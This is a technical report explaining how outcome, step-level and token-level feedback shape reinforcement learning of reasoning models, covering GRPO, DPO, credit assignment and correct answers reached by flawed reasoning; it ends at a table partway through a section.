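# Granularity of feedback in preference optimisation for reasoning models

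## How reasoning models learn from feedback

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, such as the lines of a calculation, before it gives an answer. Developers train these models partly on feedback. A person, a program or another model judges what the model has written, and a training algorithm makes text judged good more probable and text judged bad less probable. Preference optimisation, in the narrow sense, means training on feedback that compares responses ("this response is better than that one"). In a looser sense, it also includes training on scores.

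The judge can score the whole response, each step of the reasoning, or each word. This choice is the granularity of the feedback, and it matters for reasoning models mostly because their responses are long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for grade-school arithmetic and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. If the only feedback on a 30,000-token response is whether the number at the end is right, the training algorithm still needs a way to determine which of the earlier tokens helped, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

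### What a reasoning model writes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in detail how a reasoning model develops. The researchers gave a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero a template that asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides, did some more algebra, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back over the derivation from the start. As training went on, the model's responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

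The researchers had not fine-tuned the model on worked examples of this behaviour. They used a verifier, which is a program or model that checks a response. Their verifier was a program that compared the final answer with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that used the tags properly. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

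In this report, a *response* is everything the model writes for one prompt, including its reasoning and final answer. A *step* is a unit of that reasoning, such as one line of a calculation. *Outcome feedback* applies to the whole response and is usually based on its final answer. *Process feedback* applies to individual steps and often comes from a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each step. A *rollout* is a response that the model produces during training so that it can be judged.

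### Four solutions to one problem

A small arithmetic problem shows how far outcome and process feedback can come apart. Pens cost £2 for three. Ann buys 12 pens and pays with a £20 note. What is her change? The right answer is £12, since she buys four lots of three for £8. Here are four responses, each with three steps:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome score | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
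| A | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 12 ÷ 3 = 6 | 6 × 2 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 13 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| D | 12 ÷ 3 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

A has no mistakes. B has two mistakes that cancel out, so it is a *flawed positive*, a response with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step. C is correct until the final subtraction, which is wrong. D gets the division wrong, but its later steps follow correctly from the wrong number.

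The labels mark each step as right or wrong *given the steps before it*. D's second step therefore gets a 1, because three lots at £2 do cost £6, even though Ann is not buying three lots. A judge who instead compared each line's result with the correct intermediate value would label D 0, 0, 0 and would give B's second step a 1, since £8 is the price of the pens.

In this problem three valid steps guarantee a right answer. A right answer guarantees nothing about the steps.

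### From a judgment to a changed probability

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token comes out by weighted chance, and the process repeats with that token added to the text so far. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over next tokens, the model in training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

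$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Training therefore raises or lowers the log-probability of a response by changing the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the training method must determine how strongly to adjust each one.

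The *policy gradient* is the basic rule for doing so:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right].$$

$J(\theta)$ is the average reward that the policy earns, and the left-hand side is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and rollouts from the policy. $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the direction that makes the sampled token more likely in that context. The *advantage*, $A_t$, is a number. Training makes the token more likely in that context if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of $A_t$ sets the size of the change.

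Suppose the policy gave the sampled token at one position a probability of 0.2. Each candidate token has a raw score, and when the advantage is positive, the gradient pushes the sampled token's score up by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 units and every other token's score down by that token's own probability. Probability therefore moves from the alternatives to the sampled token, and the most likely alternatives lose the most score. A negative advantage reverses these changes, moving probability from the sampled token to the alternatives without any indication of which alternative was right.

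The advantage measures how much writing token $y_t$ changes the expected reward. It is $A_t=Q_t-V_t$, where $V_t$ is the average reward the policy would go on to earn from the text so far, and $Q_t$ is the average once it has also written $y_t$. REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, uses the reward without subtracting anything, so with rewards of 1 and 0, only right answers change the policy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the text so far, such as $V_t$, leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must still sum to one. A good baseline also makes individual updates much less noisy.

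The true $V_t$ is unknown, so algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the dominant algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a second network, called a value model or critic, to estimate an advantage at every token. It also clips each update to keep the policy close to the version that produced the rollouts.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, saw two drawbacks in the critic. It is usually about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation. And when only the last token receives a reward, it is hard to train a critic whose estimates are accurate at every earlier token. Their replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

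$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

$r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and the standard deviation is the population one, which divides by $G$. With outcome feedback, every token of response $i$ gets the same $A_i$. (GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and adds a penalty for drifting away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The clipping and the penalty do vary from token to token, but they contain no judgment of the text.)

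DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with groups of 16 responses. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, if eight responses in a group are right, each gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. A rare success therefore changes the policy much more than a routine one. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

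Some developers drop or change the division by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of the open model OLMo 3 left it out because they thought it magnifies the updates from questions that are far too easy or far too hard, and Mistral used the standard deviation of a larger batch for its Magistral model.

### When the feedback is a comparison

Many qualities of a response have no answer key, and people find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to put a number on either. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the gap:

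$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the gap is 1, and about 0.88 when the gap is 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect rankings of typically four to nine responses per prompt, according to Wang and colleagues, and split each ranking into pairs. They then fit a reward model to these pairs by maximising the probability of the observed choices. Finally, they use PPO to increase the policy's reward under that model, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

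Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that this could be done without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They start from a known result. For any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against drift multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solve that for the reward and out comes

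$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry only uses the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}\quad\text{for } k=w,\,l.$$

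The average is over a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The logarithm in $\hat r_k$ measures how much more probable response $k$ has become since training began, and $\beta$ times that logarithm serves as the reward. Training lowers the loss by increasing $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$. The preferred response need not become more probable, because the loss also falls when both responses become less probable, as long as the probability of the dispreferred one falls by a larger factor.

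The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the two implied rewards. The weight is large when the implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks slowly as training corrects the order. With $\beta=0.1$, if training makes the preferred response ten times likelier than it was and the dispreferred one ten times less likely, the sigmoid factor falls only from 0.5 to about 0.39. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the probability of each token has to rise by only 0.23% to make the whole response ten times likelier.

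The pairs need not come from people. Shao and colleagues built theirs by checking answers, so that a correct response beat an incorrect one.

### What gets a score, what gets an update, and what is new

Shao and colleagues also pointed out that these methods all have the same form. Each sums, over the tokens of a response, a coefficient times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The methods differ in where the responses come from and in what the coefficient is.

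| Method | What the judge scores | Coefficient on each token | Differs between tokens of one response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | nothing (people select the examples beforehand) | 1 | no |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | whole response | 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 | no |
| DPO | pair of whole responses | one positive value for the preferred, its negative for the dispreferred | no |
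| GRPO with outcome feedback | whole response | $A_i$ | no, apart from clipping and the drift penalty |
| PPO with outcome feedback | whole response | $A_t$ | yes |

People often describe a method as "token-level" or "step-level" without saying whether they mean the unit that the judge scores or the unit at which the update varies. The bottom row of the table shows that these can differ. PPO gives every token its own advantage, but in the usual setup its judge checks only the final answer.

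Where, then, do the separate values come from? *OPPO* (2026) gives the cleanest account. Ideally the advantage of a token is the change it makes to the expected reward, $A_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$. Add these changes up over a whole response and all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_t A_t=R-V_0,$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V_0$ the expected reward before the first token. Suppose the policy solves a certain problem half the time, so $V_0=0.5$, and a failing response has expected rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 after its three steps. The advantages are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, which sum to −0.5. The second step takes most of the blame, which is useful to know. Still, no one has examined the second step. The method has divided up a single verdict, with the help of a value estimate that rests on how other rollouts turned out.

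Feedback can also be finer-grained than the training signal derived from it. A PRM can score every step of a response, and the developer can then average the scores into one reward for GRPO. Combining several judgments into one number like this is called *aggregation*. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same training signal, even if the PRM scored the steps differently.

A *dense* signal gives separate values to many positions in a response, and a *sparse* one gives a single value at the end. PPO's advantages are dense even when the reward is sparse, so density alone does not measure how much feedback the judge gave.

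A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of new information, however long the response, and it carries a full bit only when the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% the average is about 0.47 bits, and at 0% or 100% it is zero. This fits with GRPO's update being empty when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong. Three separate step labels can carry up to three bits, but the amount depends on who or what produced them. A person who reads the steps may know things that the answer key doesn't contain, whereas labels calculated from the final answers of further rollouts only come from checking more answers against the key.

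Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies this kind of counting to fine-tuning models through small sets of added parameters. According to a blog summary with the same title (2025), the information supervised learning provides grows with the number of tokens, while policy gradients provide a roughly constant amount per response, through the advantage. That would explain why even the smallest possible set of added parameters matched full fine-tuning when the researchers trained models on mathematics with a variant of GRPO.

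*sft v rl* (2025) collects some replies from researchers who objected to parts of this. The important one here is Susan Zhang's argument that the constant comes from giving one binary reward per response, not from reinforcement learning itself. Rewarding each step or token means the information can grow with the length of the response. Rishabh Agarwal added that some bits are more surprising than others. Confirming a solution that the policy finds one time in a million should change the weights more than confirming one that it finds one time in ten.

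However, more information per response does not reliably improve training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) considers repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses, which makes every token a training target, as in pretraining. Counted in bits per token, this should easily beat policy gradients, but in practice it does worse. Shao and colleagues saw the same ordering in 2024, when GRPO outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh rollouts. However, their GRPO runs also used graded scores from a reward model, while the fine-tuning used a plain check of the answer, so the runs differed in more than the training method.

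Part of the puzzle probably comes from counting the target tokens as feedback when a model is fine-tuned on its own successful responses. The policy wrote those tokens itself, so they contain little that it did not already have. The only outside information is the verdict on each answer, which is at most one bit, just as in GRPO with a binary reward. Fine-tuning on successes also discards every response judged wrong.

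## What one score for a whole response can teach

Suppose the policy answers the question about Ann's pens four times, producing solutions A, B, C and D. The verifier checks only the final answers and returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and population standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives every token of A and B an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and every token of C and D an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

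| Solution | Reward | Advantage on every token | What the update pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | three correct steps up |
| B | 1 | +1 | two wrong steps and one correct step up |
| C | 0 | −1 | two correct steps and one wrong step down |
| D | 0 | −1 | one wrong step and two valid steps down |

Training reinforces B's incorrect claim that 12 ÷ 3 = 6 as strongly as A's correct claim that 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and it penalises C's correct division as strongly as its incorrect subtraction. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* has a similar example, in which a student model answers an arithmetic question with 21. Training makes that wrong response less likely but doesn't identify whether the error was in the order of operations or the arithmetic.

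### Where responses overlap

The table leaves out one thing. A and C begin with the same text, so the policy gets two instructions about the same tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when several responses share an opening, GRPO acts as if each shared token had earned the average reward of the responses that contain it. (The proof assumes one update per batch of rollouts and equal weight for every token.)

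After "12 ÷ 3 =", A and C write 4, B writes 6 and D writes 3. The +1 from A and the −1 from C cancel on the 4, so the update lowers the 3 and raises only the 6, which is wrong. The same mechanism helps at the final subtraction. A and C have identical text up to "20 − 8 =", where A writes 12 and C writes 13. The update raises the 12 and lowers the 13, which is the correction C needed, without anyone having to label a step.

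How often this happens depends on how long responses stay identical. Sullivan and Koller trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and found that in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses, at least two responses shared an opening, though a single identical first word was enough to count. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that responses to the coding problems in the HumanEval+ benchmark are about 400 tokens long and diverge within the first 10 to 20. Sullivan and Koller found that the shared portion grew as training made responses more alike. Still, most tokens in a long response probably receive only the score of their own response.

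### Why it works on average

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from this kind of signal, so the signal must be more useful than it looks in the table, which shows only one group of four. Training uses many thousands of groups.

Take one token in one context, and average over all the rollouts in which the policy writes it there. Some of these rollouts go wrong later and some go right, for reasons that have nothing to do with this token. The average reward of these rollouts is $Q_t$, so subtracting $V_t$ from each reward gives, on average, the token's true advantage:

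$$\mathbb{E}\big[R-V_t \mid x,\,y_{\le t}\big]=Q_t-V_t=A_t.$$

The single score $R$ is a very noisy estimate of each token's effect on success, but it is correct on average.

In the pens example, suppose the policy writes 4 as the result of the division in 70% of rollouts, 6 in 20% and 3 in 10% (the numbers here are invented). It then answers £12 in 90% of the rollouts that start with 4, 5% of those that start with 6, and none that start with 3. The overall success rate is 64%. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.26 for the 4, −0.59 for the 6 and −0.64 for the 3. Solution B is a fluke under these numbers, because only one in 20 rollouts that start with a 6 reaches £12. That one pushes the 6 up by 0.36, and the other nineteen each push it down by 0.64. If a wrong step led to right answers more often than the overall success rate, its average advantage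 would be positive and training would favour it.

"Effect on success" is also measured over the continuations that the policy currently writes. A sound opening that the policy can't yet finish correctly has a low $Q_t$, and training makes it less likely. Sullivan and Koller built an extreme case in which a small language model, GPT-2, walked down a tree by choosing left or right four times. One of the sixteen paths earned +1. In one setting, the seven others with the same first move earned −1, and the eight on the other side of the tree earned 0.7. Models trained with GRPO found the best path early on, but never took it in the last 50 training steps of any of the five runs. When Sullivan and Koller divided the weight on each shared token by the number of responses that shared it, the models took the best path about 75% of the time.

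Sullivan and Koller treat this as a defect in GRPO, but it also follows from the averaging argument. A model that chooses at random after the first move earns −0.75 on average on the side containing the best path and 0.7 on the other side, so early in training the first move towards the best path is a bad one.

GRPO doesn't use the plain difference $R-V_t$, so the argument also has to hold under GRPO's normalisation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean is harmless because, apart from a constant factor, it equals the unbiased method of comparing each response with the average of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the average direction for any one prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts. In large groups, an improvement on a prompt that the policy solves with probability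 $p$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt it solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes this division. It also removes the original algorithm's division by response length, which introduces a separate bias. But the extra weight on extreme prompts isn't necessarily harmful. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates taken from a real mathematics dataset. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Their simulated policy was only one adjustable number per prompt, so the result shows how the weights behave but not how a language model would learn.

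### How many rollouts the average needs

Being right on average is only useful if there are enough rollouts to average over. Suppose that at some point in a response the policy can take one of two approaches, and that one leads to a right answer 60% of the time and the other 50%. That is a large difference for a single choice. The standard formula for the number of samples needed of each is

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.8})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.25)}{0.01}\approx 385.$$

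The two $z$ values correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving the gap, to 55% against 50%, raises the number required to about 1,560, and narrowing it to 51% against 50% raises it to about 39,000.

Bay and Yearick give 8 and 16 as the usual group sizes. If a group of 16 splits evenly between the two approaches, the worse one produces more right answers about 25% of the time, and the update then favours it. The two tie about 18% of the time.

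Training doesn't need statistical significance before each update. It takes a small step after every batch, and over many batches the steps in the right direction outnumber the others. The same approach may also come up in thousands of different problems, and the evidence from all of them updates the same parameters. The figure of 385 is better read as a measure of how much sampling is needed. To learn reliably about a ten-point difference, the policy has to write about 770 full responses, or 48 groups of 16, while its other choices are also changing.

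### How much information a verdict carries

Counting bits gives the same picture from another side. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, and if the policy passes with probability $p$, the average number of bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When 5% of responses pass, a pass/fail score for a whole response carries about 0.29 bits of information on average. Most of that comes from the rare passes, since a pass carries 4.3 bits and a fail only 0.07.

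Spread over a response of 10,000 tokens, 0.29 bits is about 0.00003 bits per token. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model in pre-training can gain up to 16 bits from each token early on, and a few bits per token once it has learned to predict text fairly well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* adds that the bits from reinforcement learning also take longer to collect. The model has to generate a rollout token by token, which is much slower than processing existing text.

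One bit is also not enough to locate a mistake. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, finding it takes $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits, so at least seven verdicts. Seven would be enough only if each verdict came from a test designed to rule out about half of the remaining steps. GRPO samples new responses instead of designing such tests, and those responses may differ from the failed one in hundreds of ways.

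### Groups in which every response gets the same reward

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response is right or every response is wrong, and such groups are common. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that the advantage formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and that standard implementations set every advantage to zero. The penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies, but the rewards have no influence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that this holds even if every response in the group is unsafe.

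Bay and Yearick put the general case in one line. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, the update from that prompt is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the right responses more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.5 when half the responses are right, as with the pens, about 0.33 when one of eight is right, and zero when they all get the same verdict. GRPO learns from the contrast between right and wrong responses to a prompt, and in a unanimous group there is no contrast.

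A group of $G$ answers is all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p is the probability that a single answer is correct. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports results for a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With only instructions in the prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so a group of eight was entirely wrong with probability 0.994 and almost no group produced an update. With three worked examples in the prompt and the same questions and reward, the success rate was 18.3% and 80% of groups produced an update.

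Even with a capable model, many problems produce no update. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would produce no update, compared with 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. About 11% of the problems had the same result in all 64 attempts (mostly successes), so larger groups may never help with them. The share of groups with no gradient also changes during training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* describes a run in which it peaked at 85%.

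It is less clear how much this harms the finished model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and finds a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems on which every rollout failed. But weaker models fail more problems outright, so the correlation would be there even if the wasted rollouts did no harm. The safety experiment is more suggestive. GRPO showed no learning on 30 prompts, each used about 80 times, but began to learn when the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect that most of the 30 prompts soon produced unanimous groups, but didn't report how many did.

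Developers can work around this problem in several ways. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, which took 3.5 times as many rollouts in Bay and Yearick's simulation. *EP-GRPO* (2026) also lists GRESO, which predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP, which uses the policy's uncertainty at each token to create non-zero advantages. Developers can also compare each reward with a fixed number instead of the group mean. Training then makes every response in an all-wrong group less likely, but the group still contains no example of a correct response.

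Once the policy gets Ann's change right every time, every answer in a group is correct, and GRPO no longer distinguishes solution A from solution B.

### Why longer responses make it worse

Zhang gives typical sizes for a range of tasks. A turn here is one model response followed by what the environment returns, such as a web page or a program's output.

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
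|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 5–20 steps |
| AIME and similar competitions | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ | 20–100 steps |
| WebArena (using websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 turns |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ | 20–100+ turns |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100+ turns |

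When a long response fails, a single score penalises many correct steps along with the few wrong ones. As a toy example, suppose a response succeeds only if every step is right, and the policy gets each step right 98% of the time. With five steps, the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and a failed response contains on average one wrong step and four right ones. With 100 steps, it succeeds 13% of the time, and a failed response contains about two wrong steps and 98 right ones, all with the same negative advantage.

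The contrast that the averaging argument relies on also shrinks as responses get longer. In the short response, the policy succeeds 92% of the time if it gets a particular step right and never if it gets that step wrong. In the long one, the success rates are about 14% and zero, so training needs many more rollouts to detect the difference. Because the policy succeeds less often, more groups also contain only wrong responses. Reasoning models fix some of their mistakes, so the calculation overstates the problem for them, but the problem still grows with length.

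Zhang says in the survey that no multiplier based on length alone can predict in general how fast the problem grows, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the updates to different actions are correlated. This is a safer claim than his suggestion elsewhere in the survey that a task with 100 turns has a signal-to-noise ratio per action about a hundred times worse than a single response. Zhang thinks that uniform advantages work reasonably well for single reasoning responses, since only a few of the tokens are critical decisions, but break down for agents. If an agent makes one wrong tool call in the third turn, dozens of sensible actions after it can receive the same penalty. He cites the RAGEN project, whose agents received one score per episode and settled into repeating the same safe behaviour.

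### What outcome feedback has going for it

Despite these limits, developers use outcome feedback a lot, partly because it is easy to produce. A program can check a final answer against a key in a moment, whether the response has 200 tokens or 200,000. Nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, read the reasoning, or even know how to solve the problem. Where answers can be checked, the feedback is also hard to dispute. Two people who disagree about whether a half-finished line of algebra is a good idea will still agree about whether Ann gets £12.

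The more important reason a single score can teach a model is that the score's errors are mostly noise, which averages out over many rollouts. A model that scores steps may systematically overrate some kinds of step, and more rollouts then teach the policy that mistake more thoroughly. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) make a related argument that the signal for an update's direction can be sparse but must be reliable, while the signal for its size should be as dense as possible. In their experiments, a model learned token by token from a copy of itself that could see reference solutions. The model's accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined, and it began to mention a "reference solution" that it had never been shown. Training stayed stable when they let the correctness of the answer decide the direction and used the copy only to set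 the size of each token's update.

So, given enough rollouts, a single score per response is an unbiased guide to whether a policy reaches the right final answer, which is all it measures. A policy that always reached £12 by solution B's route would get a perfect score every time, so outcome feedback would not change it.

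## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Solution B is made up, but real models often produce responses like it. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected responses with correct answers from three open models on a set of mathematics problems, and used another model, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning. They found unreliable reasoning in 20–40% of the responses, depending on which of the three models produced them. In some, the model had guessed the answer, and in others it had skipped necessary steps.

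*ContextRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to solution B. A model had to count the horses in a picture and correctly answered four, but it had missed one horse and counted one that wasn't there.

### What the rate depends on

How often correct answers come from flawed reasoning depends heavily on the answer format. Ding and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a check of the final answer. On AIME problems, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 15.5% of its correct responses in the 2024 set and 10.9% in the 2025 set had flawed reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the figure was 45.7%. Qwen3-32B also made these judgments, but people who read 20 correct responses from each set found similar shares, with 4, 1 and 10 flawed responses respectively.

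Multiple-choice questions produce more flawed positives (right answers reached by wrong reasoning) because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Suppose a policy reasons correctly in 40% of its responses and gets the right answer in 90% of those. If incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer 2% of the time, about 3% of the correct answers are flawed positives. The share is 29% if that rate is 25%.

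Lu and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on picture questions and illustrated mathematics problems. In about 230,000 rollouts, they counted 20,600 flawed positives, which are responses that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. That is 8.9% of all rollouts and roughly 15% of those with right answers. They counted a response only if two judge models both rejected it, so the true share is probably higher. When they checked 1,000 of the counted responses by hand, 95.8% contained an error.

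The rate also depends on what counts as an error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. In eight of these, the model had repaired the mistake or made it in a line of thought that it later dropped. Another seven had a mistake in a side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions, about 1%, relied on a faulty argument. In one of these, the model had to count the eigenvalues below 14 and wrongly claimed that two eigenvalues were equal. The count was still correct because their actual values, about 11.79 and 11.85, were both below 14.

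The figure of two is not very reliable. The labels came from physicists and from a debate between AI models, and the two agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases. Still, counting all errors clearly makes these models look much worse than counting only the errors that mattered.

If the task is to prove a given statement, every finished attempt ends with that statement, so checking the conclusion can't separate a good proof from a bad one. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 200 solutions to open-ended competition problems. The solutions average 9.3 steps, of which human annotators marked about 3.9 as wrong. This is an error rate for steps, so it isn't comparable with the rates above. In one olympiad solution, the model claimed that every root of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, has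 absolute value below 1. The claim is false even in the simplest case, where the polynomial is $(r-1)(r+2)$ and has −2 as a root, and the rest of that part of the argument depended on it.

### Why outcome feedback still favours correct reasoning

Outcome feedback improves reasoning even if a fifth or more of the responses that earn a reward contain mistakes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, explain this with the main assumption that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

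For a given prompt, let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, and $\beta$ the chance when it is incorrect. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is $\mu=p_c\alpha+(1-p_c)\beta$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are then

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct reasoning}]=\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

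$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{incorrect reasoning}]=\frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If $\alpha>\beta$ and the policy produces both kinds of reasoning, the first is positive and the second is negative. So on average, training makes correct reasoning more likely, even though the verifier doesn't check the reasoning.

Suppose 60% of rollouts contain correct reasoning, and the chance of a right answer is 0.9 with correct reasoning and 0.3 with incorrect reasoning. The mean reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the standard deviation is about 0.474.

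| Responses | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All with correct reasoning | 0.9 | +0.51 |
| All with incorrect reasoning | 0.3 | −0.76 |
| Flawed positives | 1 | +0.72 |
| Incorrect reasoning and a wrong answer | 0 | −1.39 |
| One rare kind of error | 0.8 | +0.30 |

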